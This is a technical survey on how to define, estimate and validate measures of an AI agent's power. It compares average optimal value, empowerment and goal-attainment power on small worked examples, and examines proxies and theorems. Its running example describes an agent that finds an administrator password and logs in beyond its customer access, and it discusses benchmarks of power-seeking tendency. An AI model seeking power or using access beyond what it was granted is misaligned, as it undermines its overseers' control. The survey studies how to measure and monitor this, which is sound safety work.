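# Checking scalable measures of power against exact values and human judgments

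## Power, proxies and what validation has to show

In AI safety research, power is an agent's ability, from a given situation, to bring about a wide range of outcomes or goals. For example, an AI agent might manage an online shop through a web browser, at first with only a customer's access. If it then finds the administrator's password on an obscure page and logs in, it can change prices, read customer records and close accounts. Its power has increased, and whoever supervises it would want to measure by how much. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) reports an experiment built around such a login.

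Two worries motivate measuring power numerically. A very capable agent might gather power whatever its goal, because resources and open options help with almost any goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that people might also lose power through a long series of small handovers to AI systems.

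Theorists have defined power exactly, but researchers can compute its exact value only in small environments whose workings they know completely. In a large environment, such as a shop website, they have to use a proxy, which is a quantity they can estimate there in place of the exact value. Validation means checking whether the proxy still measures power.

### Decision processes and information

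The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It has states (which page is open, who has logged in) and actions (a click, a line of typed text). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters, such as an earlier login, must be part of the state.

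A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy of an agent built on a language model depends on its prompt, memory and written reasoning as well as the model, so the same model with a longer memory follows a different policy. The optimal policy for a reward function earns the most discounted reward on average, and the average amount it earns from a given state is that state's optimal value. Each reward function represents one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) measures power across many goals, so it starts from the optimal value averaged over many reward functions.

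Other measures come from information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. A choice among four equally likely outcomes carries 2 bits of uncertainty, and in general $n$ equally likely outcomes carry $\log_2 n$. The mutual information between an agent's action $A$ and the later state $S$ is the uncertainty about the state, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

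If four buttons open four different pages and the agent presses each equally often, the result is 2 bits. The result is zero if all four open the same page, or if the site picks a page at random regardless of the button pressed, however varied the pages are.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, which can make it misleading. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates this with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. The actions could be 100 candidate passwords, one of them correct. The mutual information is about 0.08 bits if the agent picks evenly among them, because it nearly always gets the error page, but a full bit if it types the correct password half the time.

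Empowerment is the largest mutual information between actions and future states that any way of choosing actions could produce. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that it measures an agent's potential influence rather than what the agent actually does. In a deterministic world, it equals $\log_2$ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Song and colleagues instead use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the agent actually follows.

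The choice of definition affects how much power the agent gains by finding the password, even when every measure is calculated correctly. Empowerment covers every possible way of acting, including typing the correct string by luck, so its value at the login form is the same before and after the agent finds the password. The average optimal value doesn't change either, because an optimal policy types the right string immediately. A researcher who wants the discovery itself to count has to build it into the model, for instance by making the password available as an action only once the agent has seen it. Effective empowerment does respond to what the agent knows, but an agent that always types the same correct password scores zero at the login form, because actions that never vary carry no information.

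### Why researchers need proxies

Computing an exact value requires the transition probabilities for every state and action, a list that gets long very quickly. In the maze that Salge and colleagues use as an illustration, the agent can move in four directions or stay put, which gives 3,125 possible sequences of five actions and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. A form that accepts eight lower-case letters allows about 209 billion different entries in a single step. The average optimal value poses a further difficulty, because its definition covers infinitely many reward functions and finding the best policy for just one is already hard.

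Text makes this harder because the agent reads only descriptions of the state, and parts of the state, like the shop's database or what other users are doing, may not appear on the page. One state can also have many descriptions. Song and colleagues give the example of a grid position written as "(1,2)" in one message and "x=1, y=2" in another. A program that estimates probabilities by counting treats these as two positions and splits its counts between them, so each further paraphrase leaves less data for each description.

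So researchers instead use estimators, which are procedures that compute a proxy from data. Some sample a manageable number of goals, in the form of tasks or reward functions, and average how well the agent does or could do on each. Others train a neural network to distinguish the future that followed an action from futures in other runs, then use the network's scores to estimate how much information the action gives about what comes next. Others measure the spread of reachable states by counting the different states an agent visits or could visit. Others give a language model the record of a run and ask it for a score.

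Each proxy has a predictable weakness. A sample of goals may omit those for which the administrator's account matters. A network learns only from the runs it is trained on. Spread does not distinguish steering from drifting, so an agent that random redirects send around a website can look powerful. A language model may respond to the word "password" whether or not the password opens anything.

### Power, gain, tendency and skill

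Four quantities travel under similar names, and a proxy for one of them can fail as a proxy for the others.

Power held in a state is a property of the situation. If the definition of power assumes the best possible play, the amount held in the logged-in session does not depend on the agent's skill or intentions.

Measuring how much power an action gains requires a baseline. One option is to compare the agent's power after the login with its power before. Turner and colleagues instead compare actions with one another, and count an action as seeking more power than an alternative if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much power. The two baselines can lead to different conclusions. If the shop is withdrawing the agent's access step by step, every action may leave the agent with less power than it had, but the action that loses the least still counts as power-seeking when actions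 are compared with one another.

The literature uses "a tendency to seek power" in two ways. For Turner and colleagues, agents tend towards an action if most of the reward functions they might have make that action the best choice. This is a claim about goals in general, not about any particular system. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a benchmark that puts language models in charge of a Linux machine, aims to measure how inclined a given model is to seek power. It counts as power-seeking only what goes beyond the needs of the task. If the owner asks for a price change that requires the administrator's account, an agent that logs in to that account gains power but does not seek it in this sense.

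Power also differs from capability, which is skill at a task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) further separates competence, or having a skill, from performance, or showing it on a given occasion. A brilliant agent in a locked sandbox has little power, while a clumsy one with administrator rights has a lot. Some proxies mix capability and power by construction. Effective empowerment, for example, depends on the agent's policy and therefore on how well it acts, and Song and colleagues propose it as a proxy for general capability. A close match between effective empowerment and task success would support that proposal but provide little evidence that the proxy measures power.

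Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the difference between capability and tendency mathematically. In their model, the chance of success rises from 0 towards 1 as capability passes the difficulty of the task. For a tendency, success is likely within a middle band and failure is likely on either side of it. For example, an administrator agent cannot do its job if it is too timid to accept any permission, and does it badly if it takes every permission on offer. They also keep their test questions easy, so that a wrong answer points to the tendency rather than a lack of skill. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to further tendencies and describes how to move a model up or down a scale from −3 to +3 with instructions in its prompt. This suggests testing any score of power-seeking tendency by deliberately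 changing the tendency and checking whether the score changes too.

### Validity and reliability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is right. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, bring this distinction from the social sciences into computing. If we measure someone's height using a ruler with coarse marks, the readings scatter around the true height, and averaging many of them helps. A ruler with its first inch sawn off gives the same wrong answer every time, which averaging can't correct. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as one of validity.

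Poor reliability in a power proxy might mean that a network ranks the same states differently after a second training run, or that two raters disagree about the same transcript. Jacobs and Wallach caution that measurements sometimes differ because the thing being measured has changed, as when adults get shorter with age. Similarly, a company may have updated its model between two measurements, in which case both could be right.

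A measure can be reliable and still be a bad proxy. In one of their cases, American health-care systems used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's needs. Cost is easy to record, and checking the records again gives the same figure. But cost also depends on access to care, so when two patients had equal needs, the one with poorer access appeared to need less.

Such a gap can open at different steps in measurement. Chehbouni and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish four levels: a broad concept (here, the everyday idea of power), a precise definition of it (such as effective empowerment), a procedure for scoring (a trained network), and the resulting scores (such as 0.3 bits for the login). Computation can test the steps from the definition to the scores. Whether the definition captures what people mean by power is a matter for argument, and different purposes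 may call for different definitions. This is one reason why *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), begins its recommendations with defining the phenomenon. It is also why validity comes in degrees, with evidence accumulating for a particular use of a proxy rather than proving the proxy valid once and for all.

### Three comparisons and their gaps

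Researchers can compare a proxy with exact values, with other estimators, or with the judgments of people. Bits, average rewards and points on a rating scale have no common unit, so the comparisons often rest on order alone. Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, measures how far two lists of scores put the same items in the same order. One replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. If there are no ties, with $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ for the number of items, this gives

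$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a proxy ranks five states correctly except that it swaps two neighbours. The squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho$ is 0.9. It is the same whether the swap affects the two weakest states or the two strongest, but a monitor that should raise the alarm at the most powerful state fails only if the two strongest are swapped. Ranks also leave out how far apart the states are. A proxy could score 1 and still estimate that the login doubles the agent's power when the exact values give a hundredfold increase, so even perfect rank agreement does not provide the number the shop's owner wanted.

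For a comparison with exact values, the researcher builds an environment small enough to solve, such as a grid of 25 squares, computes the exact value of every state and runs the proxy on the same grid. This is the most direct test of the estimator, but it checks the proxy against only one definition of power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of how likely a person is to attain each of a range of goals, and the two can disagree. A control panel with a thousand sliders that affect nothing anyone cares about offers a great deal of influence but doesn't help with any goal, and a proxy that matches empowerment perfectly would still score it highly. Accuracy on the grid also may not carry over to a website, where the estimator meets states and wordings unlike any in the test. The exact values can also be wrong, because of a programming error or a horizon too short to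 include what the password unlocks.

Comparison with other estimators needs no exact value, so it works on the website itself. But *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that several indicators may agree because they share a bias or a convention, and Jacobs and Wallach say that agreement with measures nobody has validated gives a false sense of security. If two estimators learn from the same recorded runs, and the agent never opened the administrator's panel in any of them, both will underrate the password and so agree. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that evaluators that seem to measure success may track different attributes, such as whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the rules. A low correlation between two power proxies could mean that one of them is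 bad, or that both are fine and measure different things.

A proxy for power should also agree more with measures of power than with measures of something else, such as skill or harm. The rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has a similar requirement. A study normally earns the best grade for validity only if its measure agrees with other measures of the same thing and agrees less with measures of different things.

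People can judge cases that have no exact value, and their judgments bear on whether a definition of power matches the everyday idea, which computation cannot check. Raters read a transcript of what the agent did and judge how much power it gained, or whether it was seeking power, but they have to guess at the environment behind the transcript. Chehbouni and colleagues, writing about the evaluation of machine-written text, describe how vague instructions lead annotators to interpret a task in ways its designers never intended, and "power" is easier to misinterpret than most words. A rater may give the login a high score after missing a line which says that the account can only view pages. That is an annotator error, because the rater is wrong about how much power the agent gained. Another rater may give it a low score because the owner had allowed the agent to log in. That rater has the facts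 right but has answered a question about misconduct instead of one about power.

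## Exact values of power in small environments

Five simple states are enough to show how four exact definitions of power work and where they disagree.

Suppose the online shop's control page comes in five versions. Pressing a button moves the shop permanently into one of four outcomes, A, B, C or D.

- One exit: the only button leads to A.
- Two exits: one button leads to A and another to B.
- Four exits: each of four buttons leads to its own outcome.
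- Random exits: there are four buttons, but each gives any of the four outcomes with probability 0.25.
- Unreliable exits: each of four buttons gives its own outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1.

The environment with four exits should give the agent the most power. Those with one exit and random exits should give it the least, because the agent's choice makes no difference in them. It is harder to rank two exits against unreliable exits, where the agent has four options that work 70% of the time instead of two that always work.

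### Average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$, which they write as POWER, by averaging over reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the optimal value and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does. A reward $r$ on every later step adds up to $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front brings the result back to the scale of a single reward.

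Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent presses one button and then collects the same reward forever, so the discount factor cancels out and power is the expected reward of the best button. With one exit, that is 0.5. With $n$ reliable exits, the chance that all $n$ rewards fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the highest reward averages $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.667 for two exits and 0.8 for four. With random exits, every button is worth the mean of the four rewards, which again averages 0.5.

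With unreliable exits, a button is worth 0.7 times the reward of its own outcome plus 0.1 times the reward of each of the other three, which equals 0.6 times the reward of its own outcome plus 0.1 times the sum of all four rewards. The best button is therefore the one whose outcome has the highest reward, and its average worth is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.68$.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state where choices make no difference scores exactly the mean reward, which here is 0.5, so the scale starts at 0.5 instead of zero. A score of 0.8 for four exits therefore does not mean 60% more power than the 0.5 for one exit.

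Larger environments rarely allow such shortcuts. In experiments on grid mazes at the company Gladstone AI, Edouard Harris instead drew reward functions at random and solved the maze for each one by value iteration. Value iteration starts with a guess at every state's value, then repeatedly replaces each value with the state's reward plus $\gamma$ times the best expected next value, until the values converge. Averaging each cell's value over the reward functions gives its power.

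An "exact" value computed from sampled reward functions contains sampling error. With 100 reward functions drawn separately for each state, the estimated gap in power between the state with two exits and the state with unreliable exits has a standard error of about 0.028, twice the true gap of 0.013. With 10,000 reward functions per state, the standard error falls to 0.003. Using the same reward functions for both states also reduces the error.

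### Empowerment

Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information, so it needs no rewards:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s)$$

For one, two and four exits it is just the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, or 0, 1 and 2 bits. When actions have uncertain results, one has to search for the best action probabilities. Salge and colleagues describe the standard search, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which works as follows:

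1. Give every action $a_v$ the same probability $p_v$.
2. For each action, compute how far its outcomes differ from the average outcomes: $d_v = \sum_o P(o \mid a_v)\,\log_2 \frac{P(o \mid a_v)}{\sum_i p_i P(o \mid a_i)}$.
3. Multiply each $p_v$ by $2^{d_v}$ and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Recompute every $d_v$ and take $\sum_v p_v d_v$ as the new estimate. Repeat from step 3 until the estimate stops changing.

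On a page where three buttons lead to A and a fourth leads to B, pressing all four equally often gives 0.811 bits. The score $d_v$ is 0.415 for each A button and 2 for the B button, so the update moves probability towards B. After one update, the B button has probability 0.5, the three A buttons together have the other 0.5, and the estimate reaches its final value of 1 bit.

The unreliable exits are symmetrical, so the four scores are equal from the start and the update changes nothing. Each score is $0.7\log_2 2.8 + 0.3\log_2 0.4$, or 0.643 bits. For random exits, all four scores and empowerment are zero.

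To compute empowerment over several steps, most researchers treat each complete sequence of actions as a single action. This is called open-loop empowerment because the agent commits to the sequence at the start and cannot react to what happens along the way.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure of people's power that an AI system could protect and increase. They object that empowerment does not involve goals at all. In their approach, a goal $g$ is a set of states, and a person attains it by reaching any of them. If $C_g(s)$ is the person's capability to attain $g$ from state $s$, their power is

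$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ controls how much reliability matters. The computation uses backward induction, starting from the final states and working towards the present. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) sets capability to 1 in any state that belongs to the goal and to 0 in any final state that doesn't. In every other state, capability is a discount factor times the expected capability at the next state, where the expectation uses a model of how a person with that goal would act.

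The 2025 version needs two passes. One computes how the person would act if they expected the AI to do the worst its commitments allow. The other computes the chance of attaining the goal given what the AI would actually do.

Suppose each outcome is one goal, there is no discounting, and the person always picks the best button. In Two exits, the person can reach either of two goals with certainty, so its power is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit for any exponent $\zeta$. In Unreliable exits, the person can reach any one of four goals with probability 0.7, so its power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.7) = 1.485$ bits at $\zeta = 1$ but $\log_2(4 \times 0.49) = 0.971$ bits at $\zeta = 2$. Unreliable exits has more power than Two exits when $\zeta$ is below about 1.94, and less when it is above.

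Since the exponent decides the comparison, it matters where it comes from. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper derives the formula from seven axioms:

- Only the capabilities count, and not which goals they belong to.
- Power varies continuously with each capability and rises with it.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two states does not affect which of them gives more power.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.
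- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delaying everything equally does not change the order of any two states.
- Power over two unconnected environments adds up.

The first four axioms imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal. The fifth makes each term curve upwards as capability rises, the sixth makes it a power function, and together these two require $\zeta > 1$. The last axiom produces the logarithm.

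The requirement that $\zeta$ exceed 1 rests on the fifth axiom, the preference for reliability. Suppose someone's chances of attaining two goals change from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30%. The sum of the squared probabilities rises from 0.52 to 0.58, so their power grows at $\zeta = 2$, while at $\zeta = 1$ it stays the same. Heitzig and Potham defend the preference with the intuition that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. That is plausible, but someone who values a decent chance at both goals could reject the axiom.

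The axioms do not single out $\zeta = 2$. The main argument for that value is symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If chance alone picks among the $k$ outcomes, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which is $-\log_2 k$ at $\zeta = 2$. In the example, being able to choose among four exits scores 2 bits, and having chance pick the exit scores −2 bits.

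However, the symmetry holds only if the goals leave out the starting state. Elsewhere, the 2026 paper requires every state to belong to some goal, so the person has always attained at least one goal already and power cannot be negative. Adding the starting state as a goal raises the value for random exits from −2 bits to 0.32 bits and breaks the symmetry.

Goal-attainment power also depends on how skilfully the model assumes people act. Suppose a person tends to pick better buttons but makes mistakes. With four reliable exits, they press the right button 71% of the time. At $\zeta = 2$ this lowers their power from 2 bits to 1.02, close to the score of the unreliable exits. Heitzig and Potham show that adding options eventually reduces such a person's power. With this error model, power is highest at about six buttons.

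### Power under the policy an agent follows

Effective empowerment is the only one of the four definitions that asks how the agent in fact behaves. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines it as a discounted sum of mutual information along the agent's path:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A_t;S^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$S^+$ is the state a random number of steps after time $t$, with longer gaps less likely. To compute the measure, one follows the policy $\pi$ to find the distribution of later states for each action, calculates the information at each state, and averages over the paths the policy produces. This doesn't require searching for better action probabilities, so the measure is easier to estimate from recorded behaviour.

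On the five pages, only the first press matters. If an agent presses the buttons equally often, its scores equal its empowerment. But an agent that presses its favourite of the four exits 97% of the time and each of the others 1% gets 0.24 bits, well below the score of an agent that chooses evenly between two exits.

Song and colleagues average the information over the states the agent encounters instead of taking a discounted sum. If a run contains one step on the four-exit page and nine in the final outcome, an agent that chooses evenly among the exits gets an average of 0.2 bits, against 2 bits for the sum. Figures for "effective empowerment" may therefore differ between papers for this reason alone.

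The average optimal value also has a policy-dependent version. Turner and colleagues concede that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Their formal example has two rooms. In the left room, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a third outcome and one to a fourth. The remaining actions, whose number has about ten billion digits, all lead to a fifth.

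With uniform rewards, the right room has a higher average optimal value (0.75) than the left room (0.667). An agent with no realistic chance of finding the two special actions would do better in the left room, because in the right room it could reach only one outcome, worth 0.5 on average. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the optimal policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows about. Finding the administrator's password would then raise an agent's power at the shop's login form.

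### Two reliable options or four unreliable ones

The table gives the values for the five pages. The last column is the entropy of the outcome when the agent presses buttons at random, a measure of how widely the outcomes spread.

| Page | Average optimal value | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 1 (bits) | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 (bits) | Outcome entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
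| One exit | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two exits | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four exits | 0.800 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random exits | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Unreliable exits | 0.680 | 0.643 | 1.485 | 0.971 | 2 |

Outcome entropy is the same for the last three pages, although one of them gives complete control and another gives none.

Average optimal value ranks unreliable exits above two exits, and empowerment ranks them the other way round. Both results are correct, because the definitions penalize a failed button press differently. For average optimal value, a failure means getting one of the other three outcomes, which are worth 0.4 on average when the agent was aiming for the best of the four, so it is far from a total loss. For goal-attainment power, a failure is worth nothing. Failures reduce empowerment even further, because an outcome that any button might have produced gives little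 information about which one the agent pressed.

We can measure how much each definition of power penalizes unreliability by varying how often the buttons work and splitting the failures evenly among the other outcomes. Four unreliable exits match two reliable ones when the buttons work 50% of the time under goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 1$, 66.7% under average optimal value, 70.7% under goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 2$, and about 81% under empowerment. If a proxy's ranking of the two pages at 70% is wrong under one definition, it may be correct under another.

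Randomness does not always lower empowerment. Suppose one button tosses a coin between A and B and another tosses a coin between C and D. The outcome always reveals which button the agent pressed, so empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for two exits. The average optimal value is 0.617, lower than for two exits, and goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 2$ is zero.

### Turner and colleagues' objections to empowerment

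Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that empowerment gives counterintuitive results and that their own measure does better. They describe environments in which empowerment never converges as the horizon grows, and pairs of states that have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one offers more control. Very small examples reproduce both effects.

For the first, take a home page with links to two side pages, each of which links only back to the home page, and an agent that must click at every step. From the home page, the agent can reach two places in one step but only one place in two steps, so its empowerment alternates between 1 and 0 bits as steps are added. From a side page the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, so the ranking of the two kinds of page reverses with each extra step. The average optimal value is always higher for the home page (0.588 versus 0.579 at a discount factor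 of 0.9), and both values approach 0.583 as the factor approaches 1. The objection is therefore correct, but it depends on the forced movement. If the agent may also stay where it is, empowerment is 1.585 bits for both kinds of page from the second step on.

The other objection is that empowerment misses control over intermediate states. Suppose an agent chooses one of two intermediate pages and then arrives at one of two final pages. In the first environment, the choice of intermediate page fixes the final page. In the second, the agent can choose the final page freely. The agent can reach exactly two states at each step in both environments, so empowerment is 1 bit in both. But only the second lets the agent pick the better intermediate page and the better final page independently. At a discount factor of 0.5, the average optimal value is 0.667 in the second environment and 0.617 in the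 first. At a factor of 0.9, the gap narrows to 0.667 against 0.651 because the intermediate page matters less.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the remedy of measuring information about the agent's whole path instead of its final position. This gives 1 bit for the fixed choice and 2 bits for the free one. Salge and colleagues mention a related variant, interleaved empowerment, which includes observations made between actions.

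They also object that empowerment needs an arbitrary number of steps. The objection is fair if the task already comes with a discount factor, but if nobody has specified a task, the discount factor is just as arbitrary.

Open-loop empowerment also ignores the agent's ability to react to what it sees, a weakness their examples leave out. Suppose the agent's first click sends it at random to one of two rooms, each with a left and a right button. In one room the left button gives A and the right gives B, and in the other they are swapped. An agent that looks around before pressing can get either outcome for certain. But an agent that commits to its clicks beforehand gets A half the time whatever it chooses, so two-step open-loop empowerment is zero. The average optimal value is 0.65 at a discount factor of 0.9. Letting the agent react raises its empowerment to 1 bit, although Salge and colleagues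 expect reactions to make little difference in most environments.

Each of these faults occurs only in some versions of empowerment, and changing the version fixes it. The disagreement over the unreliable exits is more fundamental, because it arises even in a single step, where horizons, paths and reactions don't matter.

### Choices behind an exact number

Even with the definition settled, a researcher has to choose its inputs, and each choice can change the ranking of states by power.

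The comparison depends partly on the distribution of rewards. If high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below $x$ is $x^2$ instead of $x$, two exits and unreliable exits tie at exactly 0.8. In a more extreme case, where each outcome has only a 1% chance of satisfying the agent's goal, the chance of success is 2.0% with two exits and 2.8% with unreliable exits, because having more options matters more than reliability. Reliability matters more when each outcome has a 90% chance, and the figures become 99% with two exits and 96% with unreliable exits. Turner and colleagues assume in their simplest results that the rewards of different states are independent, and they warn that a suitably tailored distribution could make almost any action look useful for most goals.

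The set of goals has a similar effect on goal-attainment power. If people care only whether the shop ends up in the pair {A, B} or the pair {C, D}, Two exits offers no choice and scores 0 bits. The unreliable buttons each reach their own pair with probability 0.8 and together score 0.36 bits at $\zeta = 2$, which reverses the earlier order.

The horizon affects all the measures, as shown by comparing two exits available now with four exits at the end of a corridor of five forced steps. The corridor has the higher average optimal value at a discount factor of 0.9 (0.677 against 0.667), but the lower at 0.8 (0.598). Its empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits when the horizon increases from five steps to six. Goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 2$ and a discount factor of 0.9 falls by 0.30 bits for each step of delay, so it ranks the corridor below the two exits, while average optimal value at the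 same discount factor ranks it above them. The two measures differ because average optimal value includes the rewards of the states along the corridor, whereas goals that concern only the outcomes do not.

Harris saw the same effect in the mazes. With a discount factor of 0.01, all the junctions had about the same power. With a longer horizon, power concentrated near the centre, from which every part of the maze is close. Absolute values also rise with the horizon in these mazes, where the agent can stay put. Harris says they always do, but at the home page with two side pages the value falls from 0.667 to 0.583 as the discount factor goes from 0 to 1.

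A single rule of the environment can matter just as much. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) placed two agents, representing a human and an AI, in a maze of 31 cells and computed the human's power for all 961 arrangements. The human's power was 0.680 in one arrangement and 0.653 in another. When they forbade the agents from occupying the same cell, these values became 0.640 and 0.651, which reversed the order, because the AI now blocked the human's way in the first arrangement. A researcher who left that rule out of the model would get the order wrong even if the arithmetic were correct.

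Finally, the exact values can depend on what counts as a separate state. Salge and colleagues measure empowerment from the agent's actions to its sensors, so if the sensors cannot distinguish C from D, the empowerment of four exits drops from 2 bits to 1.585. A model can also separate too many states. Suppose outcome A comes with either a blue or a green banner, at random, and the model treats these as two outcomes. The agent's control has not changed, and the empowerment of two exits stays at 1 bit. But the average optimal value falls from 0.667 to 0.646, because each version of A now has its own reward and the agent cannot choose between them. If every outcome is its own goal, goal-attainment power at $\zeta = 2$ also falls, from 1 bit to 0.58.

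Heitzig and Potham noted this problem in 2025 and advised against using single states as goals, because the results would change whenever someone refined the model. Their 2026 paper still includes such goals as an option, since a hand-picked list of goals can also be distorted, for instance by including many variations of one goal and few of another. In the banner example, treating the two versions of A as one goal restores the full bit, but this requires deciding beforehand that the colour doesn't matter.

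## What mathematical bounds between measures of power establish

Researchers who cannot compute an agent's average success across goals sometimes defend a proxy with a theorem showing that average success cannot be low when the proxy is high. Three recent results take roughly this form, each for a different pair of measures. They assume conditions that language model agents often violate. Even when those conditions hold, a proxy can satisfy the bound in every state and still rank the states wrongly.

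### Effective empowerment and average return

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* relates a person's effective empowerment $\mathcal{E}$ to $J$, the discounted return the person earns, averaged over many reward functions. Song and colleagues adapt the theorem to a language model agent acting alone:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

It has four premises:

- Every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states is equally likely, after subtracting a constant so that rewards average zero.
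- The environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy can reach every state.
- The agent is Boltzmann-rational. It picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the expected return after that action. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more reliably.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1. The theorem gives no threshold.

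The proof has two steps. The first shows that actions carry at most as much information about states in the distant future as they do about the agent's goal. This holds if each action's effect on the environment eventually fades, because an action can then carry information about the distant future only by revealing the goal, which continues to guide the agent's later actions. The second step limits how much actions can reveal about the goal. They reveal it only if the agent clearly favours some actions over others, and a Boltzmann-rational agent does that only when those actions bring a noticeably higher return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the entropy of the agent's choices is at most $(\beta/e)^2$ nats below the maximum (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

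However, the inequality can fail when $J$ is the return alone. Suppose a site has two pages and two buttons, and each button always opens its own page. This meets the premises, but with $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the left side is about 0.07 and the right side about 0.0003. The theorem scales rewards so that a whole run is worth at most 0.5 here. A single click is then worth so little that the agent chooses almost at random and earns almost nothing, although each click still determines the next page. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the mismatch worse. The proof compares only the limits of the two sides. Both limits are zero here, so they don't determine which side is larger at a given discount factor below 1.

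Song and colleagues include in $J$ a bonus for the entropy of the agent's choices. This bonus raises the right side to about 25, so the inequality holds easily. But the bonus would be just as large if neither button did anything, because the agent earns it by choosing at random. Over a long run the bonus alone can satisfy the inequality, so high effective empowerment doesn't guarantee a high return.

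The premises also fit language model agents badly. Under uniform rewards, an error page is as likely to matter as a checkout page, whereas real tasks concentrate reward on a few states. Song and colleagues found that, on tasks set in a copy of Reddit, 40% of one Qwen model's runs strayed to external websites, where the model influenced which pages it saw but not whether it completed the task.

Ergodicity is doubtful too, and the proof needs more than the stated premise. The page with four exits meets that premise, since the agent can reach every outcome from it, but the first press fixes the outcome forever. Deleting an account or sending a payment is also permanent.

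Boltzmann rationality models choices as depending on the value of each action, but a language model's choices also depend on what is in its context. In the login experiment, GPT-4o failed in all 20 runs without memory of earlier steps and succeeded in 137 of 182 runs with a memory of one step, although the correct password was equally valuable in both cases.

The factor $\beta$ makes it hard to compare models even if one accepts the theorem as stated. The theorem would guarantee an average return of 0.54 to a model with $\beta = 1$ and an effective empowerment of 0.04, but only 0.22 to a model with $\beta = 5$ and four times the empowerment. Song and colleagues call the correlation between empowerment and reward a hypothesis inspired by the theorem, and they test it by experiment rather than relying on the theorem.

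### Goal-attainment power and empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-attainment power is at least as large as empowerment when the agent makes a single choice, each outcome is one goal, $\zeta = 1$, and the agent always picks the action most likely to attain its goal.

Empowerment cannot exceed goal-attainment power. To prove this, take the highest probability that any action gives each outcome, and call the sum of these $Z$. Goal-attainment power is then $\log_2 Z$. For the unreliable exits, $Z$ is $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$. Dividing each of the highest probabilities by $Z$ gives a reference distribution, here 25% for each outcome. No action makes any outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as in the reference distribution, so each action's outcome distribution differs from the reference by at most $\log_2 Z$ bits. Empowerment cannot exceed the largest of these differences, so it is also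 at most $\log_2 Z$.

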